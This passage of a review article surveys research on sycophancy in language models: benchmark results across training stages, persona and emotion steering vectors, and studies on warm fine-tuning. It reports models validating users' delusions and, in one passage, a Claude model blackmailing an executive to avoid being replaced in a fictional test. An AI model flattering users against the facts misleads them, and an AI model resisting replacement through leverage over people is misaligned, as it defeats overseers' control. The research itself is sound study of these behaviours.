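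| Measure | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caving to rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.7 |
| Opinion mirroring | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.5 |
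| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 74.0 |

Between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning, caving fell in all three model families, while opinion mirroring and social sycophancy rose. In OLMo 3, caving fell by 18 points and social sycophancy rose by 31. Someone who tested only rebuttals would conclude that this training made the model less sycophantic.

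One reply is that base models are hard to score fairly, because they continue text and aren't trained to hold a conversation. On *ELEPHANT*, only 15% to 48% of their responses were coherent and relevant, and the table counts only those. This filter doesn't create the rise in social sycophancy, though. Counting every response would lower OLMo 3's base score from 52.9% to 36.9% and make the rise larger.

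The fall in caving is less certain. After a rebuttal, the base model's prompt ended with "Revised Answer:", which encourages a change even if the first answer was right. Supervised fine-tuning also more than doubled SmolLM3's caving, from 24.5% at the intermediate checkpoint just before it.

The later checkpoints all use a chat format, so comparing them with one another avoids most of these problems. In Tülu 3, preference optimization lowered caving from 50.9% to 45.1% but raised opinion mirroring from 84.8% to 92.0%. In OLMo 3, all three scores rose between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, so the forms of sycophancy don't always move in opposite directions.

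Even the social score combines behaviors that can move in opposite directions. Preference optimization made OLMo 3 validate people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong more often, from 74.0% to 87.6%. On the same posts, the rate at which the model accepted the poster's framing fell from 87.7% to 70.5%.

These results are also evidence against preference training being the main cause of sycophancy. That stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues, who also scored the training data with a sycophancy vector, think the earlier stages matter more. However, a sizeable part of the fine-tuning data was written by other companies' models that had already been through preference training, so human preferences may have shaped the results indirectly.

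### Do these tests measure what people mean by sycophancy?

*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy and identifies five main approaches, including giving the user a persona, asking "Are you sure?" and planting misleading keywords. None of the studies reviewed measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. The word "sycophancy" ordinarily implies insincere flattery for gain, but a model that drops its answer when challenged may just be unreliable, and one that adapts to a user's profile may be personalizing its replies. Batzner and colleagues suggest terms such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" for studies that don't measure human perception.

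The criticism matters less for factual errors than for praise and comfort. A wrong answer to a medical question does harm whether or not the patient finds the reply fawning, but whether a compliment is excessive depends largely on how people hear it. The same judge rated human answers to *ELEPHANT*'s advice questions as validating the person asking in 19.3% of cases and accepting their framing in 63.3%. The final models in Yang and colleagues' study validated users in 61% to 89% of cases and accepted their framing in 82% to 96%. The models validate users far more often than people do, but much of their acceptance of framing may be ordinary conversational behaviour.

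Li and colleagues point to the Social Sycophancy Scale, a psychometric measure whose components include uncritical agreement and obsequiousness. This division is close to the one Vennemeyer and colleagues found between agreement and praise.

### When one score is enough

A single sycophancy score is enough to catch a model that is obviously sycophantic in every way. For example, almost any mixture of these measures would probably have flagged the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. A single vector can also be enough to push a model away from sycophancy in general, as long as someone then checks which forms it reduced.

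Anyone who claims that sycophancy rises or falls with another trait, or that a developer has fixed it, should specify which kind of sycophancy they measured. On the evidence so far, researchers should score factual agreement, opinion mirroring, praise and emotional validation separately. Otherwise, Tülu 3's preference training would look like an improvement or a failure depending on the test. They should also score acceptance of the user's framing separately from validation, because the two diverged widely in OLMo 3.

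When the question is how often users get wrong answers, it is reasonable to use the label "sycophantic agreement" both for accepting a false claim at once and for abandoning a correct answer after an objection. It is less clear whether the two behaviors share a mechanism. Vennemeyer and colleagues built a new vector from the longer conversations for their multi-turn test, so that vector's success doesn't show that a vector for accepting a single false claim would also control giving in under repeated pressure.

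## Which traits and roles lie near sycophancy in activation space

If sycophancy is part of a wider character, the vectors for the other traits in that character might point in similar directions. Researchers have built vectors for personality factors and for roles such as reviewer, flatterer and skeptic, then compared them with the sycophancy vector within one model. Some traits seem to lie close to sycophancy. But several roles that strongly reduce sycophancy have vectors almost at right angles to it, so closeness is a poor guide to which traits change together.

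### Human personality factors

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, compared a sycophancy vector with vectors for the six factors of HEXACO, a standard model of human personality. The factors are honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. For sycophancy and each factor, they wrote 200 contrasting pairs of prompts and averaged the difference in activations at the middle layers. They used four small models, two from Llama 3.2 and two from Qwen 2.5, the largest of which has 3 billion parameters.

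Sycophancy was most similar to extraversion. It was also notably similar to honesty-humility, but had little or no similarity to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. The honesty-humility result is odd because, in HEXACO, people who score low on that factor are the ones who flatter others to get what they want. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty, which is part of the factor, may encourage sycophancy.

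A simpler explanation is that the vectors reflect style. Prompts written to sound extraverted and prompts written to sound sycophantic are probably both lively and enthusiastic. The researchers plan to vary the wording more to reduce this overlap. They didn't steer with any of the vectors, so the ranking is a preliminary result about similarity and doesn't measure effects on behaviour.

Two traits can also have similar vectors because people write about them together. *PERSONA* attributes the overlap between "nervous" and "careless" to descriptions of anxious people, which often mention poor attention or clumsiness. Extraverts and flatterers may likewise appear in similar passages.

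In a follow-up, *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) built sycophancy out of personality traits instead of comparing the two. They wrote system prompts for three kinds of sycophant: one that agrees out of warmth, one that flatters to win approval, and one that gives way to avoid conflict. They ran Gemma 2 9B with these prompts in 948 situations involving social pressure, then subtracted the model's activations in the same situations under a neutral prompt.

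All three kinds of sycophancy shared a dominant direction. They also differed in smaller ways, and from layer 14 onward a simple classifier could tell them apart perfectly from the activations, while a classifier that saw only the text was 57.8% accurate. The shared direction looks like a common core of sycophancy, but it may come from the prompts, because the recipe for each kind includes flexibility, a readiness to adopt other people's positions.

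The model also didn't depend on these directions for sycophancy, although adding them could be enough to produce it. Adding eight of them to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioural change for the approval-seeking kind, 86% for the warm kind and 40% for the conflict-avoiding kind. But removing the same directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of wiping out the whole layer.

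### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger map, covering 275 roles from editor and consultant to ghost and hive. Three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) played the roles, each answering 240 questions under five prompts per role. A judge model discarded answers that didn't fit the role, and the role's vector is the average of the activations over the remaining answers.

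The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the first component had fantastical or theatrical characters such as the bard at one end and sober professionals such as the analyst or reviewer at the other. The default assistant was almost at the professional extreme of this component, but somewhere in the middle on the other leading components.

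To measure this more directly, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as

*a* = *h*(default) − (1/*R*) Σ *r*ᵢ

where *h*(default) is the model's average activation when it behaves normally and the *r*ᵢ are the *R* vectors for roles it played fully. A response with a high projection onto *a* resembles the ordinary assistant, and one with a low projection resembles the average of the other characters. At the middle layer of each model, the axis had a cosine above 0.71 with the first component.

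Agreeable and critical roles both lie near the assistant end of the axis. The five roles most similar to Qwen's default include facilitator, collaborator and moderator, while reviewer is among the five closest to Llama's. Evaluator and reviewer are at the assistant end of the first component in both models. The traits closest to Llama's default include diplomatic, supportive and generous, and the most distant include petty, sarcastic and flippant. The axis therefore separates steady professionals from wilder characters. A people-pleaser and a frank reviewer could have the same position on it.

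Qwen's third component comes closer to a contrast between pleasing and criticizing. Lu and colleagues tentatively label it "empathetic" to "blunt". Caregivers, counselors and empaths are at the empathetic end, but the roles at the blunt end are hackers, spies, saboteurs, smugglers and robots, which are not typical sources of honest feedback.

Lu and colleagues do describe one case in which sycophancy grew as a model left the assistant end. A simulated user told Qwen that it was becoming conscious and kept rejecting its cautious answers. As the projection onto the axis fell, the model stopped hedging and called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The researchers replayed the same messages while preventing the projection from falling below a floor τ:

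*h* ← *h* − *a* · min(*h* · *a* − τ, 0)

In this formula, *a* has length 1. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula adds enough of *a* to raise the projection to τ. With this cap, Qwen's responses stayed measured and did not encourage the delusion.

This is a single conversation, and the floor may have worked by restoring caution in general. But when Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Moving a model towards the assistant end could therefore reduce validation of delusions but leave polite, everyday agreement in place.

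### Flatterers and deceivers

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose roles for their relation to sycophancy. Five were sycophantic, including a yes-man, a flatterer and an enabler, and five were critical, including a skeptic and a blunt adviser. They also built a deception set of eight personas who conceal information, such as a spin doctor, and seven who disclose it, such as a whistleblower. Their main model was Llama 3.2 3B.

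In each set, the first principal component cleanly separated the harmful personas from the harmless ones. This was likely, since the researchers had picked the personas as opposites. As a harder test, they used the first component and the plain difference between harmful and harmless personas to detect sycophancy and deception in ten other datasets, three of them from *ELEPHANT*. Both directions gave useful signals without any training on those datasets, though their performance varied across datasets.

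Mahadik and Skapars then combined the two sets of personas into one harmful-behaviour axis. They projected each response onto the leading components and trained probes on those few projections. Many of these probes transferred better between datasets, including between sycophancy and deception, than probes trained on the full activations. The gains were largest where the full-activation probes had transferred worst.

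This suggests that sycophancy and deception have something in common inside a small model. The common direction is weak evidence, because the researchers analyzed both groups of harmful personas together. The better transfer to outside datasets is stronger evidence, because the analysis didn't guarantee it. The sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40 responses each. With 40 responses, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.7 could easily score 0.62 or 0.78. Results on Llama 3 8B broadly agreed.

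The five sycophancy datasets also fell into two groups. Probes worked well within a group and poorly across groups, and the persona components only partly reduced this difference. That fits the evidence that sycophancy has several forms, and it means a trait could lie near one form and far from another.

The default assistant's position on such maps depends on which alternatives the researchers include. In Mahadik and Skapars's study, it lay near the harmless personas. In *Gotta Catch them all*, about 85% of the neutral model's nearest neighbours were conflict-avoiding sycophants, and Jain and colleagues conclude that the model avoids conflict by default. But that comparison included only three kinds of sycophant and no critics. The conflict-avoiding prompt may just have changed the model's behaviour the least of the three.

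### Critical roles that reduce sycophancy from a distance

The results that are hardest to fit into any account of which traits and roles lie near sycophancy come from Kelkar and colleagues, who steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with Lu and colleagues' role vectors. Each vector is the difference between the model's activations in a role and its activations as the default assistant. The vectors were built without sycophancy data, but Kelkar and colleagues used such data to choose the steering strengths.

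The test had 300 philosophical questions. In each, a user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched it. Kelkar and colleagues measured the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers:

sycophancy logit = log *p*(matching answer) − log *p*(other answer)

Without steering, the average logit was 1.01 on Gemma and 3.00 on Qwen. A logit of 1.01 means the matching answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and a logit of 3.00 means it is about 20 times as probable. The table shows the change in the average logit under each vector.

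| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built sycophancy vector, subtracted | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Peacekeeper | −0.05 | −0.71 (steered away from role) |
| Collaborator | +0.05 | −0.03 (steered away from role) |
| Pacifist | +0.10 | text broke down |
| Average of ten random vectors | −0.15 | −0.76 |

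The figures of 68% on Gemma and 98% on Qwen mentioned earlier are averages over the three critical roles, without subtracting the effect of random vectors. The random vectors in the table have the same length and strength as the critical roles. At the purpose-built vector's setting, random vectors lowered the logit by 0.22 on Gemma and 1.10 on Qwen. Subtracting the random vectors' average effects leaves Gemma's figure at 68% but raises Qwen's to more than 130%. The Gemma figure is therefore fairly solid, but the Qwen figure is weak evidence of how the roles compare with the purpose-built vector.

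Similarity to the purpose-built sycophancy vector can't easily explain the Gemma result, because the cosines were below 0.17. If steering effects simply added up, the part of the skeptic vector that lies along the sycophancy vector would change the logit by at most 0.17 × 0.88, or about 0.15. That change would also be in the wrong direction. On Gemma, the critical roles' cosines with the sycophancy vector were zero or slightly positive, so steering towards these roles moved activations only slightly towards sycophancy, if at all.

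On Gemma, the judge vector was closer to the peacekeeper vector (cosine 0.65) than to the vector for either of the other critical roles, yet it reduced sycophancy about ten times as much as the peacekeeper vector did. Some of this similarity probably arises because Lu and colleagues subtracted the same default activations to compute every role vector, so the vectors may share a component that represents little more than a difference from the usual assistant. The judge vector's effect on sycophancy must come mostly from what it doesn't share with the peacekeeper vector.

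If sycophancy were one end of a line from critic to pleaser, steering towards agreeable roles should have increased it. On Gemma the increases were tiny and inconsistent. The Qwen results hardly test this idea, because the model already chose the matching answer 84% of the time, the tuning procedure selected strengths that steered away from two of the agreeable roles, and steering with the third produced repetitive nonsense. A peacekeeper may also be the wrong role for the test, since a mediator doesn't have to share either side's view.

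Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as pointing towards the default assistant, whereas the role vectors point away from it. Yet when Kelkar and colleagues added the axis, sycophancy fell by 2.41 on Qwen, more than under any vector in the table, and by 0.38 on Gemma. Pushing Qwen towards its default and pushing it away both seemed to reduce sycophancy, which is another reason to suspect that much of the effect on Qwen comes from disturbing the model.

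In an earlier workshop abstract, Kelkar and colleagues concluded that sycophancy is better understood as a "persona-level property" than as a single steerable direction. They also wrote that the role vectors, unlike the purpose-built one, kept the model accurate when the user was right. The revised paper drops both claims. In its test of 16 true and false factual statements, Qwen answered correctly every time, both unsteered and when steered with the purpose-built, skeptic or judge vector. The data support the narrower conclusion that, at least on Gemma, more than one direction can make the model side with users less often.

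### Why similar directions don't settle the question

A cosine compares two vectors, but the side effects of steering also depend on what later layers do with the change. For a small push, the change in a trait's score is roughly

Δ*s* = α *g* · *v*

where *v* is the steering vector, α is its strength, and *g* lists how much the score rises per unit of each activation. A trait's vector and its *g* can point in different directions, because the vector includes differences that later layers ignore.

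Traits can shift together even when their vectors don't point in similar directions. Suppose a model has two activations per layer, and its sycophancy score rises by 2 points per unit of the first and 1 point per unit of the second. Steering with a sycophancy vector of (3, 4) at a strength of 1 adds 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 points. A haste vector of (4, −3) is at right angles to the sycophancy vector, but steering with it at the same strength still adds 2 × 4 − 1 × 3 = 5 points.

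If the model's warmth vector is (4, 3) and its sycophancy vector is (3, 4), their cosine is 0.96. If warmth rises by 4 points per unit of the first number and falls by 3 per unit of the second, adding the warmth vector raises warmth by 16 − 9 = 7 points, while adding the sycophancy vector changes it by 12 − 12 = 0. In this example, making the model more sycophantic doesn't make it warmer, even though the two directions are almost the same.

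Kelkar and colleagues' results on Gemma seem to include real examples of both cases. The skeptic vector is nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy vector but still reduces sycophancy, and the judge and peacekeeper vectors are similar but have very different effects.

Venkatesh and Kurapath offer more evidence that vectors needn't be similar to have similar effects. They built two vectors for each of five traits, one from average differences and one from the direction in which activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet automatic classifiers found only small differences between the texts generated with them. However, where the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, the texts may have been similar because neither vector had much effect.

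Even orthogonal directions can interact later in the network. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one direction for refusing requests changed how strongly the model represented another direction orthogonal to it. Projections onto orthogonal directions can also be statistically dependent, as *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves. For instance, if all activations have the same length, a very large projection onto one direction limits how large the projections onto orthogonal directions can be.

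It is also hard to say what counts as a high cosine. Yang and colleagues built two sycophancy vectors from separate questions in the same format and got cosines of 0.89 to 0.96 between them. A cosine of 0.5 between sycophancy and extraversion would be low compared with these, but high compared with the cosine of about 0.3 between Moskvoretskii and colleagues' early and late vectors for the same trait.

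*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) compared traits by behaviour, steering Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Sycophancy, hallucination and hyperbole were among the traits that rose most when steered alone, partly because they started low and had more room to rise. Some pairs of such traits interfered with each other, and both scores ended more than 20 points lower than when each trait was steered alone. This never happened in pairs that included a trait the model already showed by default.

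This still doesn't test whether raising one trait raises another, because Zeng and colleagues deliberately raised both. Applying two full-strength vectors may also damage the text more than applying one. A more direct test would be to steer with the sycophancy vector alone and score all the other traits, then steer with each of their vectors alone and score sycophancy.

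## Warmth, agreeableness and positive emotion

Sycophancy usually rises when researchers deliberately make a model nicer. Several teams have done this by giving models agreeable characters to play, training them to write warmly, or steering them with vectors for emotions such as love and calm. But at least one current model is both considerate and fairly hard to sway, so the link doesn't seem to be necessary.

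### Agreeable characters

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, wrote short descriptions of 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small open models play each one. They scored a character's agreeableness by having the model fill in a 40-item personality questionnaire about it, covering trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. They scored its sycophancy by sending it 4,950 messages in which a user gives an opinion and asks for agreement. A program searched the replies for key phrases and scored agreement as 1, partial agreement as 0.5 and disagreement as 0.

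| Model | Correlation of agreeableness with sycophancy | Average sycophancy in character | Sycophancy as default assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
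| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Yi 6B | −0.29 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Nine models agreed with users significantly more when they played more agreeable characters. Three of the four exceptions are weak evidence against the link. The smallest Qwen model, Gemma and Yi gave most characters nearly the same agreeableness score, so a correlation would be hard to detect, and the Qwen model also agreed with everything. GPT-OSS 20B is stronger evidence against the link, because it distinguished agreeable characters from disagreeable ones about as well as most models did, yet its sycophancy barely changed with the character it played.

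The correlation of 0.87 means that the characters lie close to a line, but the slope of that line is small. In Llama 3.1 8B, an increase of 0.2 in agreeableness, on a scale from 0 to 1, goes with an increase of about 0.07 in sycophancy. Both scores also depend on the same character description. If a character is described as avoiding conflict, the model will rate it as cooperative and then play it as someone who gives way. Much of the correlation may therefore show only that the models follow descriptions consistently.

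In all nine models with a significant positive correlation, the characters were on average less sycophantic than the default assistant. In Llama, 99.3% of the characters agreed clearly less than the default, so even kindly characters made the model less sycophantic. Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit character anchors the model's behaviour. A character with a job and a history may also have its own views, which give it a reason to disagree. Either way, niceness can't be the main reason these default assistants agree so much. Kelkar and colleagues similarly found that steering Gemma towards agreeable roles hardly raised sycophancy.

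### Training a model to write warmly

In a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute fine-tuned five models to be warmer: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. To make the training data, they took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend", keeping the facts unchanged. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives the full rewriting instructions.

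The warm models made more mistakes even when users expressed no belief. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average relative increase was 60%. For example, when a user asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat, the warm Llama 70B wrote that it was "so glad" to get the question and that many such foods "can sometimes sneak in hidden meat ingredients".

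When the user suggested a wrong answer, for example that London is the capital of France, the warm models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals. On questions with no added belief or emotion, the gap was 6.8 points. So only about 4 of the 11 points depend on what the user believes and count as sycophancy in the strict sense. The warm models would probably have made the other 7 points of errors anyway, which looks more like a general loss of accuracy.

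The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model. Expressions of anger, happiness or closeness did not change it significantly. The warm models' replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the overall effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.

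As a control, the team trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold. The changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the test conditions.

This control doesn't show which part of warmth causes the harm. The instructions for warm rewriting called for reassurance, encouragement and "validating their feelings", and those for cold rewriting told GPT-4o to remove all of these. A model that learns to validate feelings in every reply may also validate beliefs. The result might have been different if the warm replies had been friendly but less validating. Ibrahim and colleagues also put similar instructions in a system prompt, without any training. This had a weaker and less consistent effect, although it raised errors by up to 14 points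 in Qwen 32B and 12 in Llama 70B when the user held a false belief.

### Is warmth to blame, or the training data?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the Oxford study lacks an important control: models trained on the original replies, with no change of tone. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on the original replies, on warm rewrites, or on rewrites whose tone depended on the topic.

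Training on the unchanged replies lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, about as much as the 5.9 points lost after training on the warm ones. These figures are averages over the three models and three tests (misconceptions, trivia and medical questions). Shi and colleagues attribute the drops to a mismatch between the long, general conversations in the data and the short factual questions in the tests.

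Cold training left accuracy intact in the Oxford study, while neutral training lowered it in Shi and colleagues' study, so at least one of the results must depend on the set-up. Model size may be part of the explanation. The Oxford researchers used the cold control only on large models, and the one warm model that lost general knowledge was their smallest, Llama 8B. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, on far more data. They also tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, whereas the Oxford team found its losses in free text. Training a large model on the original replies and testing it in free text would help settle the disagreement.

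The objection is stronger for plain accuracy than for sycophancy. Shi and colleagues tested sycophancy with forced choices, and all three models picked the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time before any training, so warmth could not have raised the rate much.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. In one version, every answer was warm. In the other, answers were direct about mathematics, logic and law, professional about medicine and safety, warm in emotional support, and firm when a user was seeking agreement. The honesty test in the table pressures a model and checks whether its statements contradict what it otherwise treats as true. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

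| Measure | Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty under pressure | Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68 | 55 | 62 |
| Non-sycophantic answers | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 4.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

With this data, constant warmth changed accuracy on misconceptions, trivia and medical questions by no more than 3 points in any model. But it lowered honesty by 9 to 23 points, which fits poorly with the paper's title. The experiment had no neutral version, so some of this loss may again come from fine-tuning in general. In the first experiment, the warm models were more honest than those trained on unchanged replies. Warmth seems more likely to reduce honesty under pressure than to reduce factual knowledge, but the evidence is mixed.

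The two studies' results also differ on emotional users. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to their test questions. Honesty under pressure rose by 5 to 24 points in all six configurations, and sycophancy fell slightly. In the Oxford study, a user's sadness made warm models' errors worse relative to the original models. Both results may hold, because the two teams measured different behaviours. An upset user could make a model more careful about honesty but worse at recalling facts. In Shi and colleagues' tests, emotional remarks never improved accuracy on trivia.

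The trade-off returned when Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded empathetic replies. Empathy rose, honesty and factual recall fell, and sycophancy increased slightly. They describe the result as preliminary because it comes from a single run on one model.

### Steering with emotion vectors

Steering avoids some of these problems because it changes neither the training data nor the instructions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

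The researchers derived the "loving" vector from stories about characters who feel an emotion, without telling the model to flatter a user. If the vector makes the model sycophantic, that can't be because they put flattery into it, as they may do with persona vectors built from prompts that ask for praise.

The "loving" vector is normally active when Claude answers people. In eight scenarios, including one where a user complained about a useless reply and another where a user complained about a boring report, its activation rose substantially just before the reply began. During replies, it was strongest in the most indulgent passages. When one user said their late grandfather communicated by flickering the lights, activation was high while Claude acknowledged the comfort this gave and dropped when Claude explained how readily brains find patterns.

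For the steering test, Sofroniew and colleagues used conversations in which Claude could hold its position or give in to the user. They scored each reply for sycophancy and harshness, meaning unnecessary criticism or negativity. Steering strengths ranged from −0.1 to +0.1, where 0.1 means a tenth of the typical size of the activations at that layer. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector raised sycophancy. Subtracting any of them lowered sycophancy but raised harshness.

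In one example, a user claims their paintings predict the future and is afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explains that people notice coincidences and forget misses, suggests sealing a dated painting as a test, and calls the fear "real and worth addressing". With "loving" at +0.1, it encourages the delusion: "Instead of fearing your gift, perhaps paint with intention." With "loving" at −0.1, it makes much the same points as the unsteered reply, but bluntly, under headings such as "Pattern matching gone wrong". With "calm" at −0.1, it swears at the user, diagnoses a breakdown and demands that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

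The unsteered reply is the kindest of the sound replies, and none of them is more accurate. Subtracting "loving" removed the kindness without improving accuracy, because the unsteered reply had no errors. In this example, kindness and accuracy trade off only when someone steers the model away from its normal balance along a single direction.

Adding the "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" vector raised harshness, but its effect on sycophancy varied with the vector's strength. Harshness and sycophancy therefore aren't simply opposite ends of one scale, and a model can become harsher without becoming more candid.

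Adding the "calm" vector increases sycophancy but reduces blackmail, whereas one would expect the two to rise and fall together if they belonged to a single bad character. Sofroniew and colleagues placed an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 22% of runs without steering, in none with "calm" added at a strength of 0.05, and in 66% with the vector subtracted at the same strength.

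These effects may be specific to Claude. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, built the same 171 vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and found that they also responded to emotional situations. But when Hong steered with them to change which activities the model preferred, the effects had the opposite sign from those in Claude. Vectors linked to liked activities lowered preferences instead of raising them. The effects were also much smaller. Adding "content" lowered Llama's average preference rating by 4.6 points, whereas "blissful" had raised Claude's by 212. The difference in size may be because Hong steered at one layer and the Anthropic team at several. Hong didn't test sycophancy, so we don't know whether a "loving" vector would make Llama more sycophantic.

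### Can a model be warm and candid?

The clearest evidence that warmth and sycophancy are not necessarily linked comes from two recent models' results on the benchmark from Pulipaka and colleagues, which measures the two traits separately. Grok 4.6 gave a sycophantic response in 26.2% of the sycophancy scenarios, the lowest rate of the eight models tested, but failed to respond properly to users' feelings in 26.4% of the emotional support scenarios. GPT-6-Astra had a similar sycophancy rate, 27.4%, but failed to respond properly to feelings in only 0.9% of the emotional support scenarios. Repeated runs changed the emotional support score by 4 to 11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two models.

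In a smaller example, Sofroniew and colleagues compared a finished Claude model with its base version on a message from a user who had cut off friends and family in favour of the chatbot. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both. The base version's reply expressed worry, but also described being "honored" by the user's trust and spoke of maintaining their "special connection". The finished model's reply directly called the isolation a warning sign. Anthropic's training seems to have made the model more candid here without removing the activity associated with care.

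Shi and colleagues' Llama model also became more empathetic and slightly less sycophantic when they matched its tone to the topic. It scored higher than the original on all six of their main measures of empathy and gave more than twice as many non-sycophantic answers, but it still chose the sycophantic answer about 90% of the time.

Warmth and sycophancy still tend to fall together when a developer targets only one of them, as they did under the accuracy-first prompt from Pulipaka and colleagues. On a smaller set of scenarios, even an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth raised failures on feelings in two of four models. The prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth reduced GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy to 8.2% with almost no failures on feelings, so a developer can remove much of this model's sycophancy with little loss of warmth. The accuracy-first prompt reduced sycophancy further,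 to 3.1%, but failures on feelings rose to 15.5%.

The Oxford researchers suggest two sources for the link. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so models may learn from human writing that kind language and agreement go together. Human raters may also reward warmth over correctness when the two conflict. In either case, the model has learned the link, and different examples could weaken it. The researchers propose training on "warm but honest" disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but consider it an open question whether this would work.

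## Predicting sycophancy shifts from training data

OpenAI learned how sycophantic its April 2025 update was only after releasing it, and the Oxford researchers had to train warm models before they could count the extra errors. Developers would rather predict such side effects from the data, before paying for training. If a persona vector measures sycophancy inside a model, it might also help identify data that will increase the trait. So far this works fairly well when the data contains visible examples of the trait, and much less well when it doesn't.

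### What the persona-vector study claimed

The idea of predicting trait shifts from training data comes from the 2025 study that introduced persona vectors, by researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, they found that when fine-tuning changed a trait, on purpose or by accident, the model's activations moved along that trait's vector, and this movement correlated strongly with the change in behaviour. A developer could therefore monitor a trait during training. The researchers also claimed that developers can screen data before training with a score called the projection difference, which is calculated from only the original model and the data. The score was highly predictive of how behaviour would shift, and it flagged some examples that a judge model had missed and that looked harmless to people.

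For a prompt *x*, the score compares the reply in the training data, *y*, with the reply that the model would have written anyway, *y*′:

projection difference = *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)]

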